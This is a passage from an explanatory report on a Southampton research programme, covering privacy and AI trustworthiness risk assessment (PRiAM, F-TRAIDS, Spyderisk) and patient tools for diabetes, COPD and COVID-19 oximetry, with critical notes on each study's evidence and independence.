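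The team names further limits. One of MELD's investigators also co-led the foundation, so each project may have influenced the other. The test covered one area of health research, and its data users came from a single university.

### PRiAM and privacy risk

The foundation needs a consistent way to decide which projects are too risky. PRiAM, an eight-month project in 2022, worked on this with the University of Warwick and Privitar, a privacy software company. Boniface was principal investigator, and the project received £249,499, according to DARE UK's *Sprint Exemplar Projects*.

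Murakonda, Weller and colleagues (2022), in *A Privacy Risk Assessment Framework for Safe Collaborative Research*, describe existing assessments as "ad hoc, manual, opaque" and inconsistent, even within one organisation. They quote an admission in an earlier paper on the Five Safes that the framework arguably "solves no problem", because it only structures a discussion. They propose that each data holder write down its questions, sort the answers into levels for the project, the environment and the data, and assign every combination of levels to a risk tier with a predetermined decision.

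This makes decisions more consistent and easier to audit, but not objective, since each organisation still chooses its own questions and tiers. Murakonda and colleagues acknowledge this. They also say that no risk framework can settle some legal problems, such as who is responsible for a dataset once two organisations join their records.

In *Privacy Risk Framework Application Guide*, Boniface, Carmichael and colleagues (2022) then automated part of the assessment, using a hospital discharge study with fictitious data. One hospital row shows that somebody in a certain postcode has post-traumatic stress disorder, and a council row shows that a man aged 30 to 35 in the same postcode receives counselling. The rows contain no names but probably describe the same man.

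A full postcode covers about 15 homes, or 45 people at three per home. If half are male and 8% of those are aged 30 to 35 (shares chosen here for illustration), the number of men who fit is:

$$15 \times 3 \times 0.5 \times 0.08 \approx 2$$

Keeping only the first part of the postcode widens the area to about 8,000 homes:

$$8{,}000 \times 3 \times 0.5 \times 0.08 = 960$$

The team modelled this study in a risk assessment tool, which found 567 possible threats and rated the overall risk "Very High". The worst outcome was a patient's loss of privacy, which had two direct causes: a researcher could recognise someone by viewing the records or by linking them. Replacing postcodes with meaningless codes, training researchers and logging their activity dealt with the viewing threat, but the overall rating didn't change.

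This is because the tool rates a harmful consequence by its most likely cause. If $L(t)$ is the likelihood of threat $t$, then:

$$L(\text{consequence}) = \max_t L(t)$$

Linking was still highly likely, so loss of privacy was too. The risk of loss of privacy fell to "Low" only after the team also shortened the postcodes. The overall risk fell to "Medium" because a different risk was now the highest. The guide's summary wrongly gives the overall result as "Low". The rule makes it easy to see what to fix next, but it treats ten moderately likely threats the same as one.

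Part of the improvement comes from the tool's inputs, because experts had already entered how strongly each set of controls blocks each threat, and the tool lowered the likelihoods accordingly. The example therefore shows that the tool applies its rules as intended, but it doesn't test whether training and logging stop people from recognising a neighbour. It also doesn't measure how much the controls limit the research. Shortened postcodes protect patients but make it harder to find the streets where care is in short supply, which was the purpose of the study.

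### From privacy to AI

F-TRAIDS, a five-month project that Boniface led, aimed to extend this approach from privacy to the trustworthiness of AI systems. IT Innovation Centre's *F-TRAIDS* lists both the EU's Horizon Europe programme and the TAS Hub as funders, but the hub is the more likely funder because the project's website was part of the hub's.

F-TRAIDS is based on ISO 27005, an international standard for managing information security risks. Under the standard, an organisation lists its assets, identifies threats to them, rates the resulting risks and chooses controls. Security teams mostly worry about whether data stay secret, correct and available. F-TRAIDS added attributes that make an AI system trustworthy, such as explainability, transparency and data quality, along with threats to each of them.

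The following invented illustration applies the method to a model that predicts what care patients will need after discharge:

| Step | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Asset | The past discharge records from which the model learns |
| Attribute | Data quality |
| Threat | A software update makes "no new care needed" the default entry, and busy staff leave it unchanged |
| Consequence | The model learns to underestimate frail patients' needs |
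| Risk | High likelihood and high impact give a "Very High" risk |
| Control | Staff compare a monthly sample of entries with the care patients received, and stop retraining if too many differ |
| Remaining risk | If the control makes the threat very unlikely, the risk falls to "Low" |

The ratings use the same scale as the PRiAM example. The main benefit is that the hospital has to think about the default entry before it causes harm. But the ratings are still judgements, and a threat nobody has thought of won't be in the table.

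Explainability is harder to handle this way. Staff can count wrong entries, but two doctors may disagree about whether a chart of SHAP values explains a prediction. The University of Southampton's *Foundations of a Trustworthiness Risk Assessment Framework for AI Systems (F-TRAIDS)* lists open-source software, a workshop and a publication among the project's plans, but no evaluation of the method appears to be public.

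### What Spyderisk automates

PRiAM and F-TRAIDS both used a Southampton tool now called Spyderisk. The user draws a diagram of a system's assets, such as a database, a server and the researcher who uses them, and shows how they are related. Spyderisk finds the patterns in its threat library that match the diagram and works out how one problem could lead to another. It raises a threat's likelihood whenever it finds a more likely cause, until no likelihood rises further. It then suggests controls.

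Spyderisk still relies heavily on people. Experts write the library, and the user draws the diagram, decides how bad each outcome would be and chooses the controls. If the user leaves a laptop out of the diagram, Spyderisk can't find the threats to it.

Senior and Taylor added machine learning to the library in *Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments* (2025). Both work at Boniface's centre, though he isn't an author. They encoded a chain of threats that starts with corrupted training data making the training process unreliable. The model then gets the wrong parameters, which make it unreliable and its predictions inaccurate. Validating the model can break the chain by catching the wrong parameters.

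In the hospital example, that control could fail if the validation records contained the same faulty default entry, because the model's output would match them and appear accurate. The team would need records that someone had checked independently.

Senior and Taylor describe this as initial work. So far they have concentrated on accuracy and fairness, which leaves out explainability, one of the attributes F-TRAIDS started with. They report that the threats link into chains as intended, but they don't test the tool on a working AI system. Their paper came out of the European project THEMIS 5.0 and cites PRiAM but not F-TRAIDS. It is connected to F-TRAIDS mainly through the shared tool and Taylor, who worked on both.

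### How others received the foundation

Most of the published coverage is favourable and comes from organisations with some connection to the project. The Open Data Institute published a case study of it in May 2022, in a series produced with Microsoft, a partner in the foundation. The institute praised the mix of legal, social and technical expertise and credited Boniface and Neil Tape with championing the project. It also said that the foundation was "still in its infancy" and needed sustainable funding.

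The Ada Lovelace Institute's report also features the foundation as a case study. The case study isn't independent either, because Wendy Hall, who co-wrote the foundation papers, led the report's working group, according to Out-Law's *Responsible data stewardship 'could unlock economic and social value'*.

Even so, the report bears on whose interests the foundation is designed to serve. In a data trust, people place their data rights with trustees, who have a legal duty to act in their interests. The foundation offers "datatrust services", but it isn't a data trust in this sense, and the Ada Lovelace Institute classes it under corporate and contractual arrangements. Boniface and colleagues say its duties of loyalty and care are ethical rather than fully legal, because it has to serve hospitals, councils and researchers as well as patients. That choice is defensible, but a patient who felt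 let down would have less legal recourse than the beneficiary of a trust.

The report also warns that an oversight committee isn't a legal entity and can't sign contracts. Under the 2022 design, researchers make agreements with the foundation and name it in their agreements with data holders, so the foundation would need its own legal form or a partner to sign for it. A memorandum of understanding doesn't normally create a new legal body.

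### What became of it

The foundation doesn't appear to have opened a working platform. In 2022 it had a monthly operational board, a partnership board that met twice a year, and a first project on hospital discharge. The University of Southampton's undated page *Social Data Foundation for Health and Social Care* describes an established partnership but doesn't mention a working platform.

Meanwhile, the NHS built its own secure data environments. University Hospital Southampton's *Wessex health data boost for research and innovation* (2022) announced a regional one led by the hospital, one of 11 that would share £13.5 million of national funding. HDR Gateway's *Wessex Secure Data Environment (SDE)* describes a pre-release version for selected researchers, covering a region of just under 3 million people.

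The foundation and the NHS environment have a lot in common, including UHS's central role and the principle that researchers come to the data. But neither the hospital's announcement nor the gateway entry mentions the foundation, and there is no public evidence that one grew out of the other. Most likely, the NHS environment has taken over hosting data, while the foundation's ideas about governance remain mostly untested.

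The council was a founding partner of the foundation, whereas the Wessex environment's first datasets come from UHS and the university. The environment's operators say they will decide how to govern it with the public and other stakeholders. Until then, UHS's Data Access Committee oversees it, so a hospital that supplies much of the data also helps decide who may use it. An Independent Guardian would have given part of that job to someone outside the hospital.

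## Tools for patients managing illness at home

People with a long-term illness make most decisions about it themselves, between appointments. Boniface and his colleagues have worked on software for people with type 1 diabetes and for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), an incurable lung disease. During the pandemic they also studied oxygen readings from people with COVID-19.

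Patients had very different roles in these projects. In co-design, they help decide what a tool should do. Patients who only supply data may have no say in the tool, and people in a trial usually test something that others have already designed. The projects also differ in how much AI they used:

| Project | Type of software | What patients did |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes notebook | An example machine learning model | Discussed the model in design workshops |
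| Blood glucose prediction | Machine learning | Supplied data, through an earlier US trial |
| COPD flare-up prediction | Machine learning | Supplied data through an app; some later gave interviews |
| mySmartCOPD trial | A check of inhaler treatment against guidelines | Take part in the trial |
| COVID-19 oxygen study | None, only a cut-off on one measurement | Supplied data, which ambulance crews recorded |

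### Showing a risk model to people with diabetes

The diabetes work belongs to COTADS, a project that Boniface led and the TAS Hub funded. The University of Southampton's *COdesigning Trustworthy Autonomous Diabetes Systems (COTADS)* says the project aims to increase trust in AI for diabetes care during "life transitions", such as the move from children's to adult clinics. However, much of the plan concerns trustworthiness. For example, the IT Innovation Centre's *COTADS* describes recording the provenance of the AI, so that someone could trace a design requirement to its origin.

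In *Computational notebooks as co-design tools* (Ayobi, Hughes and colleagues, 2023), Boniface and 10 co-authors tried out a way for people who don't build models to criticise one. They used a computational notebook, a document that combines text, charts and runnable code and is routinely used by data scientists. In workshops, the team used the notebook to show young adults with diabetes, family carers and clinicians an example model that predicted a health risk. They later interviewed the participants about the experience.

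Participants particularly valued the interactive charts, which helped people from different backgrounds learn together and think about the good or harm the model might do. They also made fictional feature importance plots. A feature importance plot is a bar chart that ranks a model's inputs by how much they affect its predictions, and participants made up the bars to show which care needs they thought mattered.

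Suppose a student draws a long bar for exam stress, which the model doesn't record. The data scientists learn that they may be missing something, and the student doesn't need to know any statistics. The team would still have to collect data on stress and test whether it improves the predictions.

Some participants had trouble running the code, which a simpler interface could probably fix. Ayobi and colleagues also report unequal knowledge and power, which are harder to fix. A young patient may hesitate to contradict a consultant, and both may know too little to challenge a data scientist who says something can't be done.

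The findings cover what participants valued and struggled with, but not whether their ideas improved a model. No revised model from the workshops appears to be public, and no one seems to have directly compared notebooks with simpler aids such as slides or paper charts.

Related projects by some of the same researchers, without Boniface, give reasons for caution. In *Co-designing opportunities for Human-Centred Machine Learning* (2023), Stawarz, Katz and colleagues set out to find uses for machine learning, but nine months of work with 15 people with type 1 diabetes made them rethink their assumptions. The COTADS workshops started from an example model, so they were less likely to reveal that patients wanted something else entirely. In Ayobi, Stawarz and colleagues' *Co-Designing Personal Health*, participants found it hard to meet individual needs by designing as a group, which is a problem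 in diabetes because people's routines differ so much.

### Predicting low and high blood glucose

The COTADS team also built a working prediction model, described in *Explainable Machine Learning for Real-Time Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia Prediction* (Duckworth, Guy and colleagues, 2022). They used public data from a US trial of continuous glucose monitors, wearable sensors that estimate glucose throughout the day. The data cover more than 28,000 days of use by 153 people who enrolled between the ages of 14 and 24.

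At each glucose reading, an XGBoost model predicts whether the person's glucose will fall below 70 mg/dL or rise above 270 mg/dL within the next hour. Most of its 30 inputs summarise the person's glucose over the past hour, day and week, and the rest are basic details such as age and time of day. The team left out readings that were already outside this range because they would have made the task too easy, and tested the model on people who weren't in the training data.

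For low glucose, they compared it with a simple alert that goes off below 110 mg/dL and with logistic regression:

| Method | AUROC | Average precision | Readings before a low that it flagged | Other readings that it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple alert | 0.811 | 0.121 | 72% | 9.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.930 | 0.244 | 91% | 17.3% |
| XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.953 | 95% | 0.6% |

The last column matters most to someone wearing the device. Suppose 25 of every 1,000 readings come before a low. The simple alert would catch about 18 of them and raise 92 false alarms. XGBoost would catch about 24 and raise six false alarms.

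XGBoost did nearly as well for high glucose, with an AUROC of 0.989 and an average precision of 0.931.

These scores are surprisingly good for a model that has no information about meals or insulin, both of which can change glucose a lot within an hour. A hidden flaw in how the team prepared the data could produce scores like these, although none is apparent in the paper. The model needs a test on a separate dataset before anyone relies on the figures. *Explainable cluster-based learning for prediction of postprandial glycemic events* (Rehman, Contreras and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.84 for lows and 0.93 for highs on a similar measure, but for the harder task of predicting over the four hours after a meal.

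The model makes predictions only for people who wore the sensor for at least 80% of the past week, so someone who wears it on and off would often get none. Its upper cut-off of 270 mg/dL is well above 180, the usual top of the target range. A reading of 250 would therefore count as in range, though most clinicians would consider it too high.

The team used SHAP values to turn predictions into advice on a prototype dashboard. One user's glucose tended to be high around 9 p.m., so the team suggests that this person consider their insulin doses around the evening meal. That's sensible to raise with a diabetes nurse, but the model has no data on what the person ate or injected. SHAP values show what influenced the model's prediction, which isn't necessarily what raised the person's glucose.

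Duckworth and colleagues acknowledge that specific dosing advice would need insulin and carbohydrate data. They also say that information about stress, drinking, sickness and exercise would be critical for empathetic recommendations. A fictional feature importance plot could reveal gaps like these. But their paper came out ten months before the notebook study and describes neither the workshops nor any test of the dashboard with patients.

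### Predicting flare-ups of COPD

People with COPD have flare-ups, or exacerbations, in which their breathing gets much worse and they need extra medication or hospital care. Many keep a rescue pack of steroids and antibiotics at home. Early treatment is associated with faster recovery, so a few days' warning of a flare-up could be useful.

*Prediction of Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease Exacerbation Events* (Chmiel, Burns and colleagues, 2022) tested whether entries in the myCOPD app could provide that warning. Clinicians prescribe the app, and staff at its maker, my mhealth, co-wrote the study. Users rate their symptoms from 1 (normal) to 4 (bad enough to need emergency care). The team counted a 3 or 4 as a flare-up. Using 68,139 ratings by 2,374 people from 2017 to 2019, they tried to predict whether a user would have a flare-up within three days.

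Their best model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It had an AUROC of 0.727, against 0.655 for a simple rule that flags anyone whose latest rating is 2 (worse than usual) rather than 1. The gap is partly because the rule has only two risk levels, so many pairs of patients tie and each tie counts as half. When the team gave the random forest roughly the same false-alarm rate as the rule, it caught 57.6% of the ratings that came before a flare-up and the rule caught 55.1%, which wasn't a significant difference.

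The random forest's main advantage is that the team can adjust it. At one setting, it catches 92% of the ratings made before a flare-up but also wrongly flags 75% of the others. If 30 of every 1,000 ratings came before a flare-up, it would flag about 28 of those and 730 others, so roughly one warning in 27 would be right. Chmiel and colleagues suggest that this setting could be appropriate if the response carries little risk. That would allow a reminder to check inhaler technique but not a course of steroids.

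Chmiel and colleagues also had to drop 24,801 ratings because the user didn't enter another within three days. They acknowledge that someone too ill to open the app could therefore disappear from the data just when a warning mattered most.

### What app users told the researchers

In *Characterising user engagement with mHealth for chronic disease self-management*, Duckworth, Cliffe and colleagues (2024) analysed use of the myCOPD app around 727 flare-ups, which they identified from rescue pack use, and held interviews and focus groups with users. In about 60% of cases, the person had used the app on at least two-thirds of the previous 70 days.

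Their flare-up model worked best for these frequent users. But some people who used the app less often began using it more in the three weeks before a flare-up, and the model did almost as well for them. The team concludes that apps should encourage people to report when they notice a change, which is less of a burden than reporting frequently all year.

That seems reasonable, but only in hindsight did the team know which users had become more active. Someone who doesn't notice that they're getting worse won't follow the advice. The team also tested the model with simulated symptom ratings, so the scores are useful only for comparing groups of users.

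Many interviewees weren't confident they could recognise a flare-up. One had heard nurses use the word "exacerbation" but said, "You're not actually told what it is." The app data fit with this, as use of reliever inhalers peaked on the first day of a flare-up, while symptom ratings peaked days later. Duckworth and colleagues suggest that the app should prompt people to review their condition when their inhaler use goes up, which is probably the most practical idea in the study.

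The interviews gave patients more of a voice than the 2022 study did, but they were commenting on an app that already existed.

Research on predicting flare-ups has continued outside Southampton. A Bristol-led team that included staff from the company my mhealth published *Exacerbation predictive modelling using real-world data from the myCOPD app* (Glyde, Blythin and colleagues, 2024).

A good prediction might not keep people out of hospital. *Use of a personalised early warning decision support system* reports a randomised trial of another tool, COPDPredict, which "failed to show a reduction" in flare-ups that led to hospital stays. But its users had fewer admissions per person, and their quality-of-life scores suggested a benefit at six months.

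### The mySmartCOPD trial

Boniface leads the wider mySmartCOPD project. It aims to use AI to predict flare-ups several days ahead, with a clinical trial to follow, according to the University of Southampton's *my Smart COPD exacerbation management*. His university profile describes it as one of the first projects to run a national-scale trial of AI for managing a chronic disease at home.

The principal investigator of the resulting trial is Tom Wilkinson, a Southampton professor, according to ISRCTN's *A study to see if a digital app designed to support patients* (2025). The trial tests an algorithm that checks whether a person's inhaler treatment matches the 2023 GOLD guidelines, an international standard for COPD care. University of Southampton's *Participant Information Sheet* says that my mhealth built the algorithm and the university tested it. Neither document mentions machine learning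 or predicting flare-ups, so the algorithm, though it may be useful, appears to be a set of rules rather than the kind of model that Chmiel and colleagues built.

Participants enter their symptoms, flare-ups and medication in a separate trial app. If the treatment doesn't match the guidelines, the app tells them to keep taking it and ask their GP or nurse for a review. The GP or nurse then decides whether to change anything.

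Southampton Clinical Trials Unit's *mySmartCOPD* describes a plan to recruit 746 people and randomly give half of them the algorithm for six months. A pilot with the first 50 will check whether people follow the advice, and the team will interview 15 to 20 people who receive it. The main outcome is the share of patients whose treatment matches the guidelines after six months. The team will also measure flare-ups, symptoms, quality of life and safety.

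The trial's main outcome is very close to the change the algorithm recommends. A good result would show that the alerts change prescriptions, but not necessarily that patients are healthier, so the results on flare-ups and symptoms will matter more. Patients in the algorithm group can also get help from "patient advocates", non-clinical my mhealth employees who explain the alerts and how to raise them with a doctor. The control group gets no such help, so the trial can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of having someone to talk to.

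The team also invites the most active app users first, who may be more likely than others to act on an alert. Wilkinson isn't fully independent of the company either, since the paper by Glyde and colleagues lists both my mhealth and the university as his affiliations.

The trial was still recruiting in April 2026. ISRCTN lists 30 September 2026 as the last date for joining and 20 October as the completion date, but someone who joined in late September wouldn't finish until March 2027. No results appear to be public, and an ISRCTN entry from July 2025 listed June 2027 as the target for publication.

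The university says patients helped develop both myCOPD and the mySmartCOPD proposal, and it promised that patients would influence the data, the clinical model and the screens. It doesn't name any feature that changed as a result.

### Oxygen readings during the pandemic

COVID-19 can lower a person's blood oxygen before they feel short of breath. Patients in the NHS service COVID Oximetry @home therefore measured their own oxygen with a pulse oximeter, a device that clips onto a finger.

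*Validation of oxygen saturations measured in the community by emergency medical services* (Inada-Kim, Chmiel and colleagues, 2024), a related study from Southampton, tested whether patients' first oxygen readings predicted what happened to them. It covered 1,080 people with confirmed COVID-19 whom ambulance crews had seen between March and July 2020. Matthew Inada-Kim, a hospital doctor in Hampshire, led the study, and Boniface is the third of seven authors.

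The readings had an AUROC of 0.753 for predicting admission to intensive care within 30 days. Inada-Kim and colleagues report a sensitivity of 74.2% and a specificity of 70.6% for a cut-off of 93% oxygen saturation. The cut-off would catch about 74 of every 100 people who went on to become seriously ill, and wrongly flag about 29 of every 100 who didn't. The cut-off is useful to a clinician who also has other information, but a reading above 93% doesn't mean someone is safe.

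The team assessed a single measurement using the same scores that people use for machine learning models, but the study did not involve AI. Trained crews took the readings, and everyone in the study had been ill enough for an ambulance, so it did not test how well patients can monitor themselves. A patient with cold fingers and a cheap oximeter may get a less reliable reading.

South Central Ambulance Service (SCAS) says that NHS England launched the national service following the study, which was then a preprint. That supports a link, but two SCAS medical directors helped write the study, and the order of events doesn't show how much the study influenced NHS England's decision.

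According to Boniface's profile, he started a regional programme that Inada-Kim then scaled up into a £60 million national service, and the World Health Organization adopted the clinical model. The profile doesn't cite a WHO document, and even a WHO recommendation to use oximeters at home wouldn't show that the idea came from Hampshire.

*COVID Oximetry @home* (Boniface, Burns and colleagues, 2021) evaluated outcomes for the service's patients, but Inada-Kim is also an author, so the evaluation isn't independent. Any such study has to account for which patients enrolled. If doctors mainly referred their sickest patients, the service could look harmful even if it saved lives, and if the most motivated patients signed up, it could look better than it was.
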